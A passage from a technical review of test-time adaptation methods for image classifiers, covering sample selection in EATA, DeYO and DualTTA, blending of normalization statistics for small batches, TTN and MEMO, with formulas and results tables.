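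This experiment is good evidence that prediction bias causes many collapses. Nielen and colleagues call it the root cause and say that collapse doesn't start from a balanced state. That claim is harder to reconcile with Press and colleagues' long runs, in which models first became more accurate and only later declined. A small bias might have grown unnoticed during the first phase, or the clusters might have moved away from their classes for some other reason. Tracking the share of predictions in each class over those 50,000 steps would help decide between these explanations.

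## Choosing which test samples to learn from

Tent learns from every image it receives. Later methods select images based on two properties, reliability and redundancy. An image is *reliable* if the model's prediction for it is likely to be right, so making that prediction more confident should help. An image is *redundant* if it would change the parameters in much the same way as images the model has already learned from. When a bus stops in front of the roadside camera, the model may make the same correct prediction for the next fifty frames, so all of them are reliable and nearly all are redundant. A frame with an unfamiliar shape half hidden by fog isn't redundant, but the model may well misclassify it.

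### EATA's entropy threshold and weights

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022) test for both properties in EATA, a variant of Tent introduced in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*. They first checked whether some images are more useful than others by sorting ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise by entropy, running Tent on only the lowest or highest part of the ranking, and measuring accuracy on all the images. Low-entropy images helped more, and adding images with very high entropy reduced accuracy. They attribute this to unreliable gradients from very uncertain predictions, but Press and colleagues' finding that Tent can learn from misclassified images casts some doubt on that explanation.

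EATA multiplies each image's entropy $E$ by the weight

$$w(E)=\begin{cases}e^{E_0-E} & \text{if } E<E_0\\ 0 & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}\qquad E_0=0.4\ln C.$$

For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, $E_0$ is about 2.76. An image with an entropy of 1.0 gets a weight of about 5.8, one with 2.5 gets about 1.3, and one with 3.0 gets 0. The threshold is fairly lenient, since 2.76 is the entropy of a prediction split evenly among about 16 classes. Niu and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.20 to 0.55 times $\ln C$ and got the best results between 0.4 and 0.5.

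The method has to treat the weight $e^{E_0-E}$ as a constant when it computes the gradient. Otherwise, the derivative of the weighted entropy $e^{E_0-E}E$ with respect to $E$ would be $e^{E_0-E}(1-E)$. This is negative when $E > 1$, so gradient descent would make those predictions less confident.

Every selected image gets a weight above 1, so EATA takes larger steps than Tent at the same learning rate. To check whether this explains EATA's advantage, Niu and colleagues raised Tent's learning rate up to tenfold. With Gaussian noise at the highest severity, Tent's error rose from 71.6 to 87.1 percent, while EATA's was 65.0 percent.

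The weights seem to matter more than the threshold. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2024) tested them separately in *Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation*, using a slightly more lenient threshold of $0.5\ln C$. On ImageNet-C at the highest severity, Tent was 43.1 percent accurate. Discarding the images above the threshold raised this to 44.3 percent, weighting all the images instead raised it to 45.9, and doing both raised it to 47.4.

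### The redundancy test

EATA keeps a running average $m$ of the model's predicted probabilities. If $\bar y^t$ is the average prediction for batch $t$, then

$$m^t=0.1\,\bar y^t+0.9\,m^{t-1}.$$

From the second batch on, an image with predicted probabilities $p$ contributes to the update only if

$$\cos(p,m^{t-1})=\frac{p\cdot m^{t-1}}{\lVert p\rVert\,\lVert m^{t-1}\rVert}<\varepsilon,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is 0.05 for ImageNet and 0.4 for CIFAR-10. Suppose the running average gives each of 1,000 classes a share of 0.001. A fully confident prediction then has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{1000}\approx0.032$ and passes. If the predicted class had a share of 0.002, the cosine would be about 0.063 and EATA would skip the image. In practice, a few batches can't cover 1,000 classes evenly, so the test probably rejects mainly classes that have just appeared.

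The test compares only predictions, so a bus in fog and a bus at night can count as redundant if the model gives them similar predictions, even when the images look very different. Niu and colleagues justify this by saying that similar outputs produce similar gradients. This is true of the entropy gradient with respect to the logits, which depends only on the predicted probabilities. But the gradients for the scales also depend on each image's features, so two images with the same prediction can update the parameters in different directions.

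### Accuracy and computation

The table below shows ResNet-50's errors, averaged from Niu and colleagues' results over the 15 corruptions at the highest severity. The last column shows the number of images, out of 50,000 per corruption, for which each method ran a backward pass.

| Method | Error | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0% | 0 |
| Recomputed statistics | 66.5% | 0 |
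| Tent | 57.4% | 50,000 |
| EATA without its Fisher penalty | 51.9% | 26,031 |
| EATA | 52.2% | 25,150 |

The improvement over Tent was largest for reduced contrast, where the error fell from 74.9 to 55.7 percent, and much smaller for fog, where it fell from 42.5 to 40.1 percent. EATA was also more stable when Niu and colleagues shuffled all 15 corruptions together. Tent's accuracy fell to 2.3 percent, below the unadapted model's 18.0 percent, while EATA reached 26.6 percent.

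The entropy threshold and weights account for most of the accuracy gain. With Gaussian noise, they lowered Tent's error from 71.6 to 65.7 percent and the number of backward passes from 50,000 to 26,694. Adding the redundancy test lowered the error only slightly further, to 65.0 percent, but cut the backward passes to 19,121.

Skipping backward passes saves less time than these counts suggest. Frameworks such as PyTorch compute the gradient for a whole batch even when some images have zero weight. Niu and colleagues therefore ran the selected images through the network again as a smaller batch, which requires a second forward pass. EATA took 102 seconds this way, compared with 113 for Tent. When Lee and colleagues timed the methods on a different processor, EATA was slower than Tent, at 97 seconds against 86.

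### The Fisher penalty

Adapting to foggy images can make a model worse on clear ones. Niu and colleagues call this forgetting and limit it with a penalty borrowed from continual learning, the study of models that learn a series of tasks. If $\theta_i$ is a scale or shift and $\theta_i^o$ is its source value, the penalty is

$$\mathcal R=\sum_i\omega_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^o)^2,\qquad \omega_i=\frac1Q\sum_{q=1}^{Q}\left(\frac{\partial\,[-\log p_{\hat y_q}(x_q)]}{\partial\theta_i^o}\right)^2.$$

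Here $x_1,\dots,x_Q$ are unshifted images without labels, and $\hat y_q$ is the class that the original model predicts for $x_q$. The importance $\omega_i$, a form of Fisher information, is large when a small change in the parameter would strongly affect predictions on unshifted images. The penalty therefore holds important parameters near their source values and lets the others move more freely. EATA computes the importances once, before adaptation, and adds $\beta\mathcal R$ to its weighted entropy loss. It sets $\beta$ to 2,000 for ImageNet and 1 for CIFAR-10.

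Niu and colleagues used 2,000 unshifted images and found that 300 were enough for stable results. For the roadside camera, unlabeled frames from a clear day would work. But fully test-time adaptation, strictly defined, doesn't allow these extra images, and Lee and colleagues list EATA as a method that needs source data.

The penalty matters most when the model is never reset. Niu and colleagues adapted a model to one corruption after another without resetting it, and measured its accuracy on clean ImageNet images along the way. After three corruption types, Tent's accuracy had fallen to almost zero on both corrupted and clean images. EATA's clean accuracy stayed close to its original level, and its average error on corrupted images was about 52 percent, the same as with resets. Removing the penalty from EATA lowered clean accuracy considerably, so sample selection alone doesn't prevent forgetting.

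### A filter that rejected almost everything

EATA's extra settings can also cause problems. Guha Majumdar and Saha found that EATA behaved almost exactly like plain recomputation of the statistics in their CIFAR-10-C experiments. Across the 75 conditions, its accuracy differed from recomputation's by an average of 0.09 percentage points and from Tent's by 1.08. Under severe impulse noise, the hardest condition, recomputation was 63.7 percent accurate, EATA 64.0 and Tent 67.0. They conclude that filtering by reliability can restrict adaptation so much that it becomes inactive.

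The redundancy test is a more likely cause. Guha Majumdar and Saha set its threshold to 0.05, which Niu and colleagues used for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, instead of the 0.4 that Niu and colleagues used for CIFAR-10. With ten classes and a balanced running average $m$, $p\cdot m=0.1$ for any prediction $p$, while $\lVert m\rVert=1/\sqrt{10}$ and $\lVert p\rVert$ is at most 1. The cosine similarity between $p$ and $m$ is therefore at least 0.316, so a threshold of 0.05 rejects every image, however reliable. An image could pass only if the running average gave its predicted class a share below about 1.6 percent. Guha Majumdar and Saha also used the ImageNet value of 2,000 for the Fisher penalty, which would restrain any remaining updates.

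The results on their long stream fit this explanation. EATA's accuracy was 72.46 percent both when Gaussian noise first appeared and when it returned 160 batches later. Recomputation had the same accuracy both times, while Tent's rose from 74.37 to 76.37 percent.

In Niu and colleagues' own CIFAR-10-C runs, which used a threshold of 0.4, EATA adapted on 8,153 of every 10,000 images and had a slightly lower error than Tent (19.7 against 20.2 percent). The study is therefore weak evidence against EATA as designed, but it shows that a filter can easily turn off adaptation without anyone noticing. Accuracy still looked good because the recomputed statistics provided most of the gain. An operator could detect the problem without labels by logging how many images pass each test.

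### Confident predictions based on the background

Low-entropy predictions aren't necessarily reliable, because a model can be confident for a bad reason. Lee and colleagues show this with Waterbirds, a dataset of bird photographs pasted onto new backgrounds. In the training set, 95 percent of waterbirds appear over water and 95 percent of land birds over land. In the test set, the background doesn't predict the type of bird. In the combination of bird and background that the model classified worst, the quarter of images with the lowest entropy had the lowest accuracy. An entropy filter would select these mistakes for the model to learn from. The background is misleading throughout that group, so the result doesn't show that confident predictions are less accurate overall.

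Lee and colleagues analyze the problem with a linear classifier whose inputs are separate factors, such as an object's shape and its background. Let $v(x)$ be an image's factors and $\hat y=\pm1$ the predicted class. An entropy step on that image changes the classifier's weights in proportion to $\hat y\,v(x)$, so the gap between the average scores of the two classes changes in proportion to

$$\hat y\,v(x)\cdot d,\qquad d=\mathbb E[v\mid y=+1]-\mathbb E[v\mid y=-1],$$

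where the averages are over the test data. They call an image harmful if this number is negative, because learning from it brings the two classes closer together.

For example, suppose the classifier gives waterbird shape a weight of 2 and water in the background a weight of 3. At the test site, waterbirds score 0.4 higher than land birds on shape but 0.2 *lower* on water, so $d=(0.4,-0.2)$. Consider two images that the classifier labels as waterbirds:

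| Image | Shape, water | Confidence | Entropy | Effect on the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on a beach | 0.9, 0.2 | 91.7% | 0.286 | +0.32 |
| Land bird over open sea | 0.2, 1.0 | 96.8% | 0.143 | −0.12 |

With two classes, EATA's threshold is $0.4\ln2\approx0.277$. It would reject the helpful image and learn from the harmful one.

The example assumes that the link between water and waterbirds is reversed at test time. In the Waterbirds test set, the link is absent rather than reversed, so the background part of $d$ is zero and the proof doesn't directly explain the failures there. The proof fits ColoredMNIST better, where the color of a digit agrees with its class for 80 percent of training images but only 10 percent of test images.

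**DeYO.** Lee and colleagues' remedy, whose name stands for Destroy Your Object, adds a second test of reliability. It cuts the image into a 4×4 grid and shuffles the pieces, which destroys the object's shape but keeps its colors and local texture. It then measures how far the probability of the originally predicted class $\hat y$ falls:

$$\mathrm{PLPD}=p_{\hat y}(x)-p_{\hat y}(x').$$

Here $x'$ is the shuffled image, and PLPD stands for pseudo-label probability difference. If shuffling lowers the probability of "waterbird" from 0.90 to 0.25, the difference is 0.65 and the prediction depended on shape. If the probability falls only to 0.85, the prediction probably relied on the water. DeYO learns from images with low entropy and a large difference (above 0.3 in the main ImageNet-C experiment), and it gives more weight to those with lower entropy or a larger difference.

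The table shows average accuracy and accuracy in the worst group of images, in percent.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | ColoredMNIST, average | ColoredMNIST, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 83.2 | 64.9 | 63.4 | 20.1 |
| Tent | 83.0 | 54.1 | 57.1 | 9.8 |
| EATA | 82.4 | 52.4 | 60.8 | 18.0 |
| DeYO | 87.4 | 73.9 | 78.2 | 67.4 |

On Waterbirds, Tent barely changed average accuracy but lowered worst-group accuracy by more than 10 points, and EATA's entropy filter didn't prevent this. DeYO improved both measures, but Lee and colleagues tailored some of its settings to the dataset, including a learning rate five times higher for Waterbirds and no entropy filter for ColoredMNIST. On the ordinary corruptions of ImageNet-C, DeYO's advantage over EATA was much smaller, with 48.6 percent accuracy against 47.8.

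Even DeYO's selected images are often misclassified. Lee and colleagues sorted 50,000 images with severe Gaussian noise using the unadapted model:

| Entropy | Fall in probability | Images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | small | 42,095 | 9.9% |
| high | large | 1,513 | 33.7% |
| low | small | 1,426 | 33.5% |
| low | large | 4,966 | 49.1% |

The classifier was correct on about 46 percent of the low-entropy images, so adding the shape test raised accuracy by only about 3 points. The selected images also included only about a third of all the correctly classified images.

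These figures describe only the start of adaptation. Before adaptation, 6,392 images had low enough entropy to pass the filter, but 33,943 passed during DeYO's run on the same noise. As the model becomes more confident, the entropy of more predictions falls below a fixed threshold, whether or not they are right. An entropy filter therefore becomes less selective as adaptation continues, including when the model is becoming overconfident.

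In *ETAGE*, Shamsi, Becirovic and colleagues (2024) argue that the probability in the shape test can fall sharply just because the model is very sensitive to any change in that image. For a small change $\delta$, the fall is approximately $-\nabla_x p_{\hat y}(x)\cdot\delta$, which can be large when the gradient is large. They therefore also reject images with large gradients. The small-change approximation is doubtful here, since shuffling a 4×4 grid changes most of the image. But the general concern is reasonable, because a fall in probability doesn't prove that the model was using shape.

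They tested the extra filter on CLIP, a model trained to match images with text. Average accuracy rose from DeYO's 87.4 percent to 91.1 percent on CIFAR-10-C, and from 74.1 to 74.6 percent on CIFAR-100-C. In the same comparison, EATA scored 1.5 percent on CIFAR-100-C, close to random guessing among 100 classes. A score that low suggests EATA was run with unsuitable settings, so the ranking of the methods may not be reliable.

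### Learning from rejected images

Recent methods try to use the images that these filters discard. *SPARNet* (2025) splits each batch at an entropy threshold and applies self-supervised learning to the uncertain images, so that the model can still learn about the new conditions from them. *POEM* (2025) instead looks for reliable images that a fixed entropy range misses. It also points out that very confident predictions provide little gradient. EATA's weights can't make up for this because they never exceed about 16 on ImageNet.

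Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) go further in *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation*. Their method, DualTTA, *raises* the entropy of predictions that are probably wrong. It compares each image with two altered versions. In one, shuffled patches destroy the content. In the other, random changes to the channel means and standard deviations in an intermediate layer alter the style but keep the content. DualTTA then sorts the images by how far the predicted class's probability falls:

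- If it falls by more than 0.4 when the content changes and by less than 0.7 when the style changes, the prediction is probably right, and DualTTA lowers its entropy.
- If it falls by less than 0.4 when the content changes and by more than 0.7 when the style changes, the prediction is probably wrong, and DualTTA raises its entropy, with half the weight.

DualTTA ignores all other images. A probability can fall by 0.7 only if it starts at 0.7 or higher, so the second group consists of confident predictions, which an entropy filter would normally accept. On 50,000 images with impulse noise, 71 percent of the first group's predictions were right and 82 percent of the second group's were wrong.

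Nguyen and colleagues also added the entropy-raising step to EATA and DeYO. The table shows average accuracy in percent. PACS and Office-Home contain photographs, drawings and other kinds of pictures of the same classes. The models trained on one kind of picture and adapted to the others.

| Method | ColoredMNIST | PACS | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 63.5 | 72.3 | 59.1 |
| Tent | 56.5 | 75.0 | 61.1 |
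| EATA | 60.7 | 72.5 | 52.3 |
| EATA, also raising entropy | 62.3 | 73.5 | 55.7 |
| DeYO | 78.0 | 75.2 | 59.1 |
| DeYO, also raising entropy | 79.2 | 75.7 | 59.7 |
| DualTTA, only lowering entropy | 80.7 | 75.5 | 61.1 |
| DualTTA | 82.1 | 76.0 | 61.5 |

Raising entropy helped in every case, but usually by less than 2 points. DualTTA outperforms DeYO mostly because it better chooses which images to lower entropy on. Selection didn't always help. On Office-Home, Tent learned from every image and did better than both EATA and DeYO. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that shuffling patches is a poor test when classes differ in texture or fine detail.

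The largest gain, 3.4 points for EATA on Office-Home, may have little to do with detecting mistakes. In that version, the "probably wrong" images were the confident ones with predictions closest to the running average, so they were the most redundant, not the least reliable. Raising their entropy makes the model less likely to predict the same few classes too often, so it may have helped for the same reason as Nielen and colleagues' weights against prediction bias.

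On ImageNet-C, DualTTA was slightly more accurate than EATA with a vision transformer (63.0 against 62.4 percent) but less accurate with a group-normalization ResNet-50 (41.8 against 45.4 percent). DualTTA was also more accurate than EATA with batch normalization, but that comparison may contain an error, because Nguyen and colleagues list the unadapted network at 0.8 percent accuracy, while Lee and colleagues measured 18.0 percent for the same architecture.

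## Small batches and single inputs

A roadside camera that must classify every frame immediately can't collect a batch of 64 first. Working with so few images causes two problems. Means and variances computed from a few images are noisy, which affects every method that recomputes statistics. Also, the entropy of a single prediction can be minimized trivially by making the model more confident in the answer it already gives. Group normalization avoids the first problem because it doesn't use batch statistics, but it doesn't solve the second.

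### Why many pixels do not replace many images

One image gives each channel many values to average, for example 3,136 in a feature map of 56 by 56 positions. But these values come from the same scene under the same light, so they are far from independent. Suppose the activation at position $p$ of image $i$ is

$$x_{ip}=\mu+a_i+e_{ip},$$

where $a_i$ is the difference between image $i$'s own average and the overall mean $\mu$, and $e_{ip}$ is what remains at that position. Let their variances be $\tau^2$ and $\omega^2$. Even if the remainders are independent, the average over $n$ images with $P$ positions each has the variance

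$$\frac{\tau^2}{n}+\frac{\omega^2}{nP}.$$

More pixels reduce only the second term. If the total variance is 1 and differences between images account for 0.2 of it, the mean estimated from a single image has a variance of about 0.2. The image's 3,136 values then estimate the mean about as precisely as five independent values would.

With a batch of one, batch normalization becomes instance normalization, which standardizes each channel using only the current image. This removes differences between images in a channel's average. If a channel responds to wheels, its average is probably higher for a photograph of a bus than for one of a lake, but after instance normalization both averages are zero. Losing these differences does the most harm near the output, where most convolutional networks average each channel over the whole image before classifying it. If nothing came between the last normalization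 layer and this averaging, every image would get the same class scores. A ReLU in between preserves some differences, but the classifier was not trained to use them.

In *TTN*, Lim, Kim and colleagues (2023) found that a Wide ResNet using test statistics from single images had an error of 90.00 percent on CIFAR-10-C, the same as always predicting one class. A network can learn to work with instance normalization if it is trained with it from the start. Nado and colleagues trained one this way and found that it was better calibrated on CIFAR-10-C than a network with ordinary batch normalization, but less accurate than one with recomputed statistics.

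### Blending source and test statistics

The source statistics are precise but describe the wrong data, while the test statistics describe the right data but are noisy. Schneider and colleagues combine them. For a batch of $n$ images, they give the source statistics a weight of $N/(N+n)$ and the test statistics a weight of $\lambda=n/(N+n)$:

$$\bar\mu=(1-\lambda)\,\mu_s+\lambda\,\hat\mu_t,\qquad \bar\sigma^2=(1-\lambda)\,\sigma_s^2+\lambda\,\hat\sigma_t^2.$$

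The hats mark estimates from the batch. The constant $N$ acts like a count of imaginary images with the source statistics. Setting $N=0$ gives plain recomputation, and a very large $N$ gives the unadapted network. With $N=16$ and one test image, the test statistics get a weight of 1/17, or about 6 percent.

To study the choice of $N$, Schneider and colleagues derive bounds on the expected squared Wasserstein distance between the blended statistics and the true target statistics. Two terms in these bounds concern the mean, and together they are its expected squared error:

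$$\mathbb E\big[(\bar\mu-\mu_t)^2\big]=\frac{N^2(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2+n\,\sigma_t^2}{(N+n)^2}.$$

The first term in the numerator is the bias from using source statistics, and the second is the noise from using a small batch. Differentiating with respect to $N$ gives

$$\frac{2n\left[N(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2-\sigma_t^2\right]}{(N+n)^3},$$

which is zero when

$$N^*=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2}.$$

If the shift moves the mean by a quarter of a standard deviation, $N^*=16$. Substituting $N^*$ into the formula gives an error of $\sigma_t^2/(N^*+n)$, so using the source mean is equivalent to adding 16 test images. With a variance of 1, the source mean alone has an error of 0.0625. Sixteen test images alone have the same error, and blending them with the source mean halves it. A single test image alone has an error of 1, and blending it with the source mean lowers the error only from 0.0625 to 0.0588.

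This calculation counts each image as one value, although an image's average over many pixels varies less than a single activation does. If differences between images make up a fifth of the variance, the best $N$ in the example falls from 16 to about 3. The calculation also leaves out errors in the variance, and it treats one channel at a time, whereas the method uses a single $N$ for channels with very different shifts. Schneider and colleagues say that their model does not account for the special structure of deep networks, and they suggest an $N$ between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images.

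### Accuracy at different batch sizes

The table shows the mCE that Schneider and colleagues measured for ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. The unadapted network scores 76.7.

| Images per batch | $N=1$ | $N=16$ | $N=128$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| 4 | 81.1 | 67.5 | 72.2 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| 16 | 66.8 | 64.3 | 66.2 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 63.2 |
| 64 | 63.3 | 62.8 | 61.7 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 61.9 |

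With $N=16$, adapting on a single image improves on no adaptation, and the resulting score of 71.4 is the best single-image score for any $N$ listed. Four versions of ResNet-50 trained to be more robust also improved by about 2.5 to 4 points with one image and $N=16$. With test statistics alone ($N=0$), the network needed about 8 images to match its score without adaptation, and most of the improvement came within the first 16 to 32 images.

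In the calculation above, test statistics alone do as well as source statistics when $\sigma_t^2/n=(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2$, which happens at $n=N^*$. A smaller shift should therefore require a larger batch. This fits the results on other datasets, where test statistics alone helped only with batches of more than 32 images on ImageNet-R and more than 64 on ObjectNet.

Nado and colleagues found that performance leveled off at somewhat larger batch sizes. They measured the Brier score, the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the true label, on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity. Batches of 100 worked well, and larger ones improved the score only slightly. On ImageNet-C, performance leveled off at 100 to 250 images. The two studies differ less than they appear to, since Schneider and colleagues' scores also keep falling by a point or two beyond 32 images.

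The calculation wrongly gives the same $N^*$ for every batch size, which implies that the weight of the source statistics approaches zero as batches grow. Schneider and colleagues found that the best $N$ instead rose from 16 for one image to 32 for 16 images and 128 for 64, so the source statistics kept a weight of about two thirds from 16 images onward. With 64 images and $N=128$, the mCE was 61.7, slightly better than the 62.2 from recomputing the statistics on all 50,000 images.

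Lim and colleagues found similar results on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity when they fixed the weight of the test statistics and varied the batch size. The table shows error in percent.

| Weight of test statistics | 200 images | 16 images | 4 images | 1 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 |
| 0.1 | 14.0 | 14.1 | 14.7 | 15.5 |
| 0.3 | 12.1 | 12.7 | 15.2 | 17.4 |
| 0.5 | 12.4 | 13.7 | 18.3 | 24.9 |
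| 1 | 14.5 | 17.1 | 26.3 | 90.0 |

Even with 200 images, a weight of 0.3 was better than full replacement. Noise in the estimates probably doesn't explain all of this, since it should be small with that many images. Fully matching the test statistics may not be the best correction. For example, blur can leave an edge-detecting channel with almost no signal, and dividing by its very small test standard deviation would amplify whatever noise remains. Kimura's conclusion that a large test sample should replace the source mean entirely is about how accurately the mean is estimated, so it doesn't apply to classification accuracy.

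In the second row, a test weight of 0.1 achieves about two thirds of the best possible improvement with batches of 200. This also explains why one image can help so much despite its small weight. Small corrections probably add up across dozens of normalization layers.

**Running averages.** When images arrive singly but share a condition, the model can also collect statistics over time. After each image, it updates a stored mean,

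$$m\leftarrow(1-\rho)\,m+\rho\,\hat\mu_t,$$

and does the same for the variance. With $\rho=0.1$ and independent images, this is about as precise as a plain average of 19 images, and with $\rho=0.01$, of 199. Schneider and colleagues report that a running average closely matches adaptation on the full dataset even at batch size one, although they give no scores for it. The variance needs some care, because averaging the variances within single images leaves out the differences between images. A larger $\rho$ forgets old conditions faster, which helps when fog clears, but makes the estimates noisier.

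### Separate weights for separate channels

A single blending weight treats all channels alike, although a corruption may shift some of them strongly and others hardly at all. Lim and colleagues' method, test-time normalization (TTN), learns a test weight $\alpha_c$ for each channel. It blends the means as before and the variances as

$$\tilde\sigma^2=\alpha\,\hat\sigma_t^2+(1-\alpha)\,\sigma_s^2+\alpha(1-\alpha)(\hat\mu_t-\mu_s)^2.$$

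This is the variance of a mixture of source and test data, and the last term accounts for the distance between their means. If a channel has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on source data, and mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5 on foggy test data, equal weights give a variance of 1.625, compared with 0.625 under Schneider and colleagues' formula.

TTN learns the weights after the original training and before deployment, in two stages that need labeled source data:

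1. It alters training images, for instance by changing their colors, and computes the gradients of the training loss with respect to each scale and shift, for both the original and the altered image. If the two gradients point in different directions, the channel is sensitive to the alteration and gets a larger initial weight.
2. It then trains the weights to classify altered source images correctly, with a penalty for moving far from their initial values. All other parameters stay frozen.

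The learned weights were highest in the early layers and fell toward the output. Lim and colleagues suggest that early layers respond more to an image's style, which the corruption changes, and later layers more to its content.

The next table lists Lim and colleagues' error rates, in percent, for each method at the highest severity. For the fixed blend, they took a suitable $N$ for each batch size from Schneider and colleagues' results.

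| Method | CIFAR-10-C, 200 images | CIFAR-10-C, 4 images | CIFAR-10-C, 1 image | CIFAR-100-C, 200 images | CIFAR-100-C, 1 image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.3 | 18.3 | 18.3 | 46.8 | 46.8 |
| Test statistics only | 14.5 | 26.3 | 90.0 | 39.3 | 99.0 |
| Schneider and colleagues' blend | 12.2 | 14.5 | 16.1 | 36.6 | 44.0 |
| TTN | 11.7 | 13.9 | 18.0 | 35.6 | 57.7 |

TTN is the most accurate for larger batches, but on single images it does worse than the simpler blend and, on CIFAR-100-C, even worse than no adaptation. This is probably because its weights, which average about 0.4, were learned on batches of 200 and don't change for smaller batches. When Lim and colleagues multiplied all the weights by 0.4, the single-image error on CIFAR-10-C fell from 18.0 to 15.2 percent, while the error with 200 images rose from 11.7 to 13.2 percent. An obvious combination would keep the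 learned differences between channels and lower all the weights for smaller batches, but they did not test a rule for doing so.

Adapting to single images also raises the error on uncorrupted data. On the original CIFAR-10 images, TTN matched the unadapted network's 4.9 percent error with batches of 200, but its error was 10.0 percent with single images.

TTN's advantage is clearer in Lim and colleagues' ImageNet-C results. With single images, its error was 88.5 percent, compared with 91.1 for the fixed blend and 93.3 without adaptation. But Niu and colleagues measured an error of only 82.0 percent for an unadapted ResNet-50 at the same severity. Lim and colleagues' starting network therefore seems unusually weak, so these improvements may not carry over to a standard one.

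**MixNorm** creates altered copies of a single image to form a small artificial batch, and keeps a moving average of the statistics. Lim and colleagues quote its published error on CIFAR-10-C as 15.1 percent for single images, lower than that of both the fixed blend and TTN. When the corruption changed from image to image, its error was 18.8 percent, slightly worse than no adaptation. The fixed blend's error stayed at 16.0 percent in that setting because it uses nothing from earlier images.

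### Entropy steps with small batches

Noise in the normalization statistics also makes Tent less accurate. On ImageNet-C, Lim and colleagues measured an error of 66.6 percent for Tent with batches of 64, 72.6 percent with batches of 16, 93.4 percent with batches of 4 and 99.9 percent with single images.

They had already guarded against noisy gradients by adding up the gradients from about 64 images before each update, instead of updating after every small batch. An operator can do this with single images too, since the model can classify each one immediately and only the update has to wait. Sharing one update among many images also makes the trivial solution harder to reach, as a larger batch does. But accumulating gradients can't help when the predictions come from bad statistics, which explains why Tent still failed.

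Using TTN's blended statistics removed most of the damage, lowering Tent's single-image error from 99.9 to 91.0 percent. The entropy steps still made the model worse, since TTN without them had an error of 88.5 percent. With batches of 4, they helped only slightly, lowering the error from 77.0 to 76.7 percent. Single-image updates are also erratic. In Shamsi and colleagues' experiment, results varied by 12 points across random seeds.

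### MEMO and marginal entropy

Zhang, Levine and Finn (2021), in *MEMO*, tackle the trivial solution by creating many predictions from one image. The name stands for marginal entropy minimization with one test point. For each image $x$, the method does the following:

1. Create $B$ randomly altered views $\tilde x_1,\dots,\tilde x_B$, usually 64 for ResNet-50.
2. Average the model's predictions, $\bar p=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}p(\tilde x_i)$.
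3. Take one gradient step on all the model's parameters to lower the marginal entropy $H(\bar p)=-\sum_c\bar p_c\log\bar p_c$.
4. Classify the original image with the updated model.
5. Restore the original parameters.

The views come from AugMix, which applies random chains of simple image operations and mixes the results. AugMix excludes operations that resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C.

Marginal entropy differs from the average entropy of the views by a measure of their disagreement:

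$$H(\bar p)=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}H(p_i)+\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\mathrm{KL}(p_i\,\|\,\bar p).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence in the last term is zero only when a view's prediction equals the average. Suppose one view of a foggy vehicle gives "bus" a probability of 0.98 and another gives "truck" 0.98. The two views' entropies average only 0.10, but the marginal entropy is 0.69, the maximum for two classes, and lowering it requires the views to agree.

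Suppose three views give "bus" probabilities of 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.57. Minimizing each view's own entropy would push the third view further toward "truck", while minimizing the marginal entropy pushes it toward "bus". If most of the views are wrong, MEMO strengthens the wrong answer. The objective also still has a trivial solution, which is to predict the same class for every input. When Zhang and colleagues left out the resets, the model tended to collapse to this solution.

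The following table shows their results for an ordinary ResNet-50. MEMO and the single-image entropy method both include Schneider and colleagues' blend with $N=16$.

| Method | Images used at once | ImageNet-C, mCE | ImageNet-R, error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1 | 76.7 | 63.9% |
| Averaging predictions over views | 1 | 77.9 | 61.3% |
| Blended statistics | 1 | 71.4 | 61.1% |
| Blend and plain entropy, no views | 1 | 70.4 | 60.0% |
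| MEMO | 1 | 69.9 | 58.8% |
| Blended statistics, $N=256$ | 256 | 61.6 | 59.7% |
| Tent, online | 64 | 54.4 | 57.7% |

On ImageNet-C, the blend accounts for 5.3 of MEMO's 6.8 points of improvement. Plain entropy minimization on one unaltered image adds another point, and the 64 views add only half a point more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the views are important, but the mCE scores for this network hardly support that. The views matter more on ImageNet-R, where they account for 1.2 of the 5.1 points of improvement.

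The case for using altered views is much stronger for a small vision transformer with robust training. Blending lowered its mCE from 49.4 to 48.0, and plain entropy minimization on one image lowered it to 47.9, but MEMO lowered it to 40.6. Minimizing the average entropy of the views, with no reward for agreement, gave 41.2. So nearly all the benefit came from using many altered views, and little came from minimizing marginal rather than average entropy. Even the average entropy of 64 different views is harder to minimize trivially than the entropy of a single prediction.

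MEMO can also help when there is no shared corruption to correct. The ResNeXt-101 pretrained on billions of Instagram images had an error of 54.9 percent on ImageNet-A. Averaging predictions over views lowered this to 49.1 percent, and MEMO lowered it to 43.2. For this network, Zhang and colleagues left out the blend, which on its own raised the error to 58.9 percent. On easier images, the gradient step may not be worthwhile. MEMO and averaging over views both reduced a small ResNet's error on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 from 9.2 to 7.3 percent.

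MEMO's main drawback is that it is slow. On Zhang and colleagues' hardware, it took 0.97 seconds per image with 64 views, compared with 0.025 seconds for blending alone. A camera recording 30 frames a second would deliver 29 new frames while the model processed one. Creating the views takes most of this time, and they created them one at a time, so parallel processing should help. With four views, MEMO took 0.10 seconds per image and still brought a clear improvement on ImageNet-R.

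For a camera in lasting fog, a running average of the statistics is better than MEMO because it needs no extra views or gradient steps. If it does match full adaptation, ResNet-50's mCE would be about 62 rather than 70. MEMO is better suited to unrelated photographs from many users, where the previous image is a poor predictor of the next.

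## Unbalanced classes and correlated test streams

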